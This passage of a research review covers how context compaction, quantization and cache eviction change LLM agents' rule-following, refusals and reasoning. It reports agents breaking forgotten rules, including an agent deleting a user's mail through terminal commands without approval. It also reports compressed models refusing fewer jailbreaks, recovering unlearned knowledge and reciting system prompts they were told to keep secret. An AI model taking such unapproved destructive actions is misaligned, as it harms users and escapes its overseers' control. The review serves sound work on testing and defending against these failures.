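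Models that never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so agents that lose a rule seem to act much like agents that never had one. The increase in violations was 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but only 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's Social Security number.

Chen also edited the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, but never broke it when Chen put it back. This is strong evidence that omitting the rule caused the violations. The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke company-specific rules in 7% of attempts when it worked from its own summaries, and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

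The 30% figure depends on Chen's tight limit on summary length. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of rules kept in the summary from 23% to 88% and reduced violations from 28% to 7%.

Avoiding compaction would not fully protect a rule, because agents also break rules for other reasons. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have started it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that models follow prohibitions less often as a conversation grows, even without compaction, while compliance with instructions to do something holds up better. Its preferred explanation is that an old prohibition competes with all the newer text for the model's attention.

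### When less history helps

Trimming can improve an agent's work by removing text that no longer matters. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) tested coding agents that saw placeholders instead of old tool outputs. Using placeholders was the cheapest method in four of five setups, cutting the cost by more than half in some. The share of problems solved rose by 7.0% in one setup and 8.5% in another, but fell by 11.8% in a third. The margins of error were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the savings are clearer than any effect on quality.

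Summaries can help too. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), compaction raised GPT-5.4's score on one data-analysis test by 6.4 points. But among agents that tended to stop early, it raised the share of long, repetitive runs from 11% to 23%. Although compaction shortened the context, it also multiplied the number of model calls by 1.7 to 3.1.

Salle and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar task scores whether compaction started at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. On one of three benchmarks, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 with the earlier compaction. When the small model Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, Opus 4.6's score on that benchmark did not clearly change, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

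An agent can get good benchmark results even after losing its rules. It can reread its files to recover most of what it needs to finish the task, and the score may not reflect whether it followed instructions about how to work. A developer who chooses a compaction method by task score alone could therefore not notice that the rules were lost. Salle and colleagues also point out that *The Complexity Trap* kept the original task prompt in view throughout, so its agents could not lose the rules in it.

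### Keeping standing instructions in force

The most direct remedy is to store rules outside the conversation and put them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and add any lasting rule to a separate list. The list captured 90 to 95% of the inserted rules. With it, models chose the compliant answer to a two-option question 93 to 96% of the time, up from about 54%. Asking the summarizing model to preserve every rule was much less effective. In the set of joined chats, at most 38% of rules survived this way, compared with 90% with the separate list.

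The inserted rules began with "For the rest of this session," which made them easy to recognize. A hint such as "I'd rather you left the old folders alone" would be harder to recognize as an instruction.

Chen's version kept each rule word for word and reinserted it after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all seven models. The agents did not become too cautious. In a test with three models, they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history.

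How a scaffold presents a stored rule can also matter. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), agents satisfied 10 of 19 constraints drawn from earlier sessions. When the scaffold presented these constraints as instructions still in force, agents satisfied 18 of 19. A generic summary under the heading "Key points from memory" did not help on that test (8 of 20), though it did on a harder one.

Wang and colleagues' method adds new rules to the list, but old rules also need to be removed when a user withdraws them, for example by allowing an action that a rule restricted ("go ahead and delete them"). *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a related finding that when facts changed, memory that only added entries did worse than no memory, while removing contradicted entries preserved accuracy. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines another problem, in which a summary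 adds a rule that nobody gave. Keeping the user's exact words and the source of each rule makes outdated and invented rules easier to catch.

Many scaffolds already have files for standing instructions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends rereading rules from their source at each compaction instead of relying on the summary. After the accident, Yue's agent wrote the approval rule into its memory file. OpenClaw can also save notes to files just before compaction, but if the model chooses what to save, it can overlook the same rule it would have left out of the summary.

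Software can also check each summary for missing rules. Zerhoudi and colleagues sort an agent's instructions by type, keeping safety rules and procedures intact while compressing preferences and old events. A program then restores any missing rule or marks the summary as unsafe. This preserved 96% of safety rules over five rounds. An agent with 25 safety rules would still lose one on average, and the check can't find a rule that the sorting step failed to recognize.

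None of these methods forces the agent to obey. In the inbox experiment, the software didn't block deletions made without approval, and the agent deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions even when the instruction was restated. In a safer design, the delete tool would not run until the user approved a specific list of messages through a separate button that the agent can't press, so approval would not depend on what the agent remembers. The block has to cover every route to the mailbox. Yue's agent deleted mail through terminal commands, so restricting one delete tool would not have stopped it. Read-only access to the account would have let it make suggestions but not delete anything.

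## What smaller weights and caches change in a model's behavior

Anyone who reads a summary can see if it omits a rule. But an agent can also stop following a rule that is still in its conversation word for word. To save memory and time, the software that runs a model may round the model's weights, delete some of them, or discard part of what the model has computed from the text so far.

### Rounding, pruning and eviction

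Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. Four bits can represent 16 values, such as −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1:

stored number = weight / step, rounded to a whole number

restored weight = stored number × step

A weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 and restored as 0.2. With 8 bits, the same range holds 256 values, and the weight would be restored as 0.231. With 2 bits, the range holds only four values, and the weight would be restored as 0.4.

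A model multiplies its weights by inputs computed from the text, then adds up the results. Suppose one weight is 0.234, which rounds to 0.2, and a second is 0.26, which rounds to 0.3. On common text both inputs are 1, so rounding moves the output from 0.494 to 0.5. On rare text the second input is −1, so the output moves from −0.026 to −0.1, almost four times its original size. Rounding 0.26 down to 0.2 instead would shrink the error on the rare text from 0.074 to 0.026, but it would raise the error on the common text from 0.006 to 0.094.

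GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds weights in the way that least changes each layer's output on a sample of text called calibration data. If the rare text makes up 1% of the sample, GPTQ rounds up because that gives the lower average error. AWQ, another common method, uses the sample to find and protect the weights that matter most, as Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*.

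Pruning sets weights to zero, usually starting with those closest to zero. Some large models divide their layers into "experts", only a few of which process each token. Developers can also prune these models by removing whole experts.

Developers can also shrink the key-value cache, the model's store of intermediate results for the text so far, by quantizing its entries or evicting some of them. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones and evicts those in between. H2O keeps the tokens that the model has used most so far. Both policies rely on the text already processed to guess which tokens the model will use later.

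### Changed answers behind a steady average

The first evidence of uneven losses came from image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed half the weights of a network that sorts photos into 1,000 classes. Overall accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. With 90% of the weights removed, the number of such classes was 637. With 8-bit quantization it was 119, but their statistical threshold would flag about 50 classes by chance.

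The images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed were often hard for people too. Volunteers judged that 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, so some of the apparent losses were on images with no clear right answer.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, compared the effects of compression on different groups of people. Their networks judged whether a celebrity in a photo was blond. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate of wrongly calling someone blond rose by 50% for men (from only 0.93% to about 1.4%) and by 6% for women. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photos, and the researchers concluded that compression preserves average accuracy by doing worse on rare cases. The rate of missing someone who was blond grew more for women, although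 the original network already missed 63% of blond men.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) extended this point to language models. In its main comparison, six quantization methods kept accuracy within 2% of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flips nearly cancel because a model tends to be less sure of its wrong answers, so a little noise changes them more easily. On one test, a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model that started with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change about 53 of its wrong answers. If half of those 53 became right, accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points, although 56 answers had flipped.

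Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, can hide changes in the same way, because tokens that became more likely offset those that became less likely.

The models in these three studies are old, and newer work has added a control the studies lacked. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three small chat models harmful requests and supplied the first words of a compliant reply. Using 8-bit copies of the models changed whether 3 to 10% of the replies were judged harmful, but did not significantly change the overall share of harmful replies. Some flips are therefore noise, and a count of them means little without knowing how many a harmless change produces.

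### Longer reasoning and endless loops

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found no loss with 4-bit weights and no increase in output length. But Lian and colleagues tested newer models and found that quantization often made their reasoning longer. The table gives averages over six reasoning tests.

| Version | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B reasoning length | Qwen3-30B accuracy | Qwen3-30B reasoning length |
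|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 72.5% | | 74.8% | |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 71.6% | +12% | 74.6% | +4% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 73.2% | +8% | 74.1% | +14% |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 67.1% | +49% | 74.7% | +19% |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 45.7% | +276% | 68.4% | +33% |

No test had more than 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the damage to the small model at 3 bits is far too large to be chance. Lian and colleagues also had the models always pick the most likely next token, which can encourage repetition. This way of picking tokens or the choice of models may explain why their results disagree with the earlier paper.

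Longer reasoning can use up the time that quantization saves. Four-bit weights let hardware generate tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, yet the quantized Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds on one set of problems, compared with 285 for the original. With GPTQ, its reasoning on those problems was 28% longer, enough to cancel a 1.28-fold speedup.

On a test of agents that use tools over several turns, quantizing Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with GPTQ cut its success rate from 52.1% to 31.4%. The model still made almost as many tool calls per task (7.36, down from 7.56), so a developer who tracked only the number of calls would have missed the decline.

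At 2 bits, models can fail to stop generating text, the opposite of the length collapse seen in training. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit and 2-bit versions of two models.

| Test | Qwen3-32B, 16 bits → 2 bits | Qwen3-8B, 16 bits → 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 94.8% → 94.4% | 94.3% → 85.1% |
| Grade-school word problems | 95.8% → 93.3% | 96.1% → 52.7% |
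| MATH-500 | 93.0% → 65.0% | 92.4% → 17.2% |

Some of the failed attempts repeated themselves without reaching an answer. In others the model found an answer, then kept checking and restating it until it ran out of tokens. On the tasks where 2-bit models were unstable but still useful, average reasoning grew from about 1,800 tokens to 12,200, and the model that was meant to be faster took more than four times as long as the original when it handled one request at a time.

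Software can catch much of this. Alimaskina and colleagues used software to check for a 20-token phrase that appeared at least four times in the last 1,024 tokens. If the model had already given an answer, the software returned it. Otherwise, it restarted the problem with the 16-bit model. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%, but a good part of the gain came from the 16-bit model. On the three hardest combinations of model and test, the combined system was only about 9% faster than running the 16-bit model throughout.

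Low precision doesn't always make a model loop. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), a 2-bit model with all its experts solved 107 problems, and none of the 11 attempts that hit the token limit were looping. After the researchers removed three-quarters of the experts, it solved 71, and all 44 attempts that hit the limit were loops. The harm from very low precision can therefore range from fairly minor to severe, depending on the model.

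### Refusals that move in either direction

Compressing a model can make it refuse fewer harmful requests without lowering its text quality, so the general quality checks that developers often rely on can miss the change. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions in the AWQ and GPTQ formats. In GGUF, a format common on home computers, the 8-bit, 6-bit and 5-bit versions changed refusals by less than 3 points, as scored by a judge model. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to large ones.

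Quantization can make a model more or less compliant with harmful requests. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop isn't clearly an improvement. With Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply, and the share of replies that continued into harmful content rose from 18.0% in the original to 24.2% in the 4-bit copy, as scored by a judge model. Kaya, the only human labeler, found a rise of 19 points, with a wide margin of error.

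Kaya then tested whether any error of that size would have the same effect. Random errors as large as the real rounding errors shifted the models in both directions, and the average shift was close to zero. Applying half of the real error to Llama still cut its compliance by 5.8 points, even though the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. The direction of the change therefore depended on the particular rounding errors. This would explain why audits disagree. An AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 points less often in Kadadekar's tests, while Kaya's AWQ version showed no significant shift. The two also used different prompts, however, so rounding errors may not explain the whole difference.

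### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

Developers sometimes train a model to forget particular material, such as private or copyrighted text. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that quantizing such a model can restore what it was trained to forget. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reported that, in a test based on news articles, models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the material after unlearning at full precision, and about 54% after quantization to 4 bits.

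Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.234 to 0.221. If 4-bit quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.2 and the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) argues more generally that a change much smaller than the rounding step will usually leave a weight in the same interval. For a change of 0.013 and a step of 0.1, that happens about 87% of the time if weights are spread evenly. If it happens across most of the model, quantization restores something close to the model before unlearning.

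As a remedy, the 2024 paper proposes larger changes to the weights that matter most for the unwanted knowledge. A developer who tests only the full-precision model would see no reason to do this. The same rounding could in principle undo safety training that changed the weights only slightly, but it doesn't explain why Kaya's 4-bit Llama refused more.

### Instructions dropped from the cache

Cache eviction can make a model ignore one instruction while following others. Chen, Geh and colleagues tested five eviction policies on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025). Each system prompt began with a rule not to reveal the instructions, followed by a task instruction. As the researchers compressed the cache, the models kept following the task instruction but increasingly recited it to users who asked. At extreme compression they revealed less again, because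 the cache no longer held enough of the text to recite.

The policies had evicted far more of the secrecy rule than of the task instruction. When the rule came last, the models became worse at the task instead. This is easy to understand with StreamingLLM, which first evicts text that is neither at the very start nor near the end.

One fix is to evict the same share of every instruction. If a system prompt has a 100-token rule and 900 other tokens, and the cache has room for 400, the policy keeps 40 tokens of the rule and 360 of the rest. Another fix is to keep a few crucial tokens permanently. Both helped StreamingLLM a lot but did little for H2O on Llama 3. They also require someone to mark where each instruction begins and ends, which is practical for a fixed system prompt but much harder in a long conversation.

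Heavy cache eviction can make a model's answers nearly worthless. In *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026), this happened with every eviction policy under aggressive compression until the researchers protected the tokens at the edges of the prompt, which mark where the instruction and the question are. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) found damage that is harder to spot. Models with compressed caches could keep giving right answers on mathematics, science and medical calculations while the reasoning behind them became invalid or incomplete.

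### Where compression is nearly harmless

Most studies find little damage at 8 bits. The 2025 study of reasoning models found no loss when both the weights and the numbers passed between layers used 8 bits. For agents, *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) found that 8-bit versions of Qwen3 models from 14 to 235 billion parameters did as well as the originals or slightly better. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model tested that got worse.

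The answers that do change are mostly ones the model was unsure of. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) looked at 19,233 questions that a 27-billion-parameter model had answered with at least 90% confidence. The model's two 8-bit versions changed none of those answers, and its two 4-bit versions changed 4 and 28.

Rounding to eight bits can still change a model's answers. One method in Dutta and colleagues' experiments, which rounds the numbers passed between layers as well as the weights, changed 36% of the right answers that Yi-34B gave on a general-knowledge test. The effect also depends on the conversion software. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) converted the same image models with several 8-bit tools, and some of the conversions reduced accuracy and changed a large share of the outputs.

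Caches can also shrink a lot without much harm when the discarded text is repetitive, as long reasoning often is. *R-KV* (2025) kept nearly full performance on reasoning tasks with 10 to 34% of the cache. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) found that eviction policies such as H2O sometimes outperformed the full cache, though small caches could make the reasoning longer.

### Testing the version people will use

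Better calibration data is the remedy that takes the fewest resources. When Lian and colleagues replaced Wikipedia text with mathematical reasoning, the 3-bit Qwen3-4B's average accuracy rose from 28% to 65%, and its reasoning shrank from about 30,000 tokens to 12,000. *Q-realign* (2026) applies the same idea to safety. It calibrates on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, and it restored the safety of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model in 40 minutes on one graphics card. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) changes the quantization objective to penalize more heavily any errors in behavior learned from safety training.

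A handful of safety prompts may not be enough. In the two-weight example, the rounding that suits the rare text gives the lower average squared error only once that text makes up about 65% of the sample, and that rounding increases the error on the common text. Too much protection can also reduce safety. *AnchorKV* (2026) adds a safety term to cache eviction, but at the term's strongest setting, attacks succeeded more often than without it.

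In Lian and colleagues' tests, training the model with rounding switched on, as DeepSeek did for V4, worked better than calibration. It brought the 3-bit model to 68%, compared with 73% for the original. But *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way at 2.79 bits still ran out of tokens on 95% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 27% for the original. The researchers argue that such a model must also train on text it generates itself, because that is where its errors build up.

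After any kind of compression, developers should compare the model's answer to each prompt with the original model's answer. Kaya tested 400 jailbreak prompts and found that only the original Llama complied with 54 of them and only the 4-bit copy complied with 13. If the differences were noise, the two numbers should be about equal. Running an 8-bit copy on the same prompts shows how many answers to expect to switch between refusal and compliance after a change that does no harm. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) likewise tracks each prompt whose response changes from refusal to compliance. For eviction, *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) lets a developer limit how often a request gets a worse answer than it would with the full cache.

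The comparison has to use the exact files and software that people will run. Kaya tested two versions of Qwen2.5-3B that both averaged 5 bits per weight, and only one became more likely to continue a harmful reply. The comparison also has to use the same token limit as the product. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the 2-bit Qwen3-32B looks fast because the limit cuts its loops short. With a limit of 32,000, it writes far more but gets hardly any more answers right.
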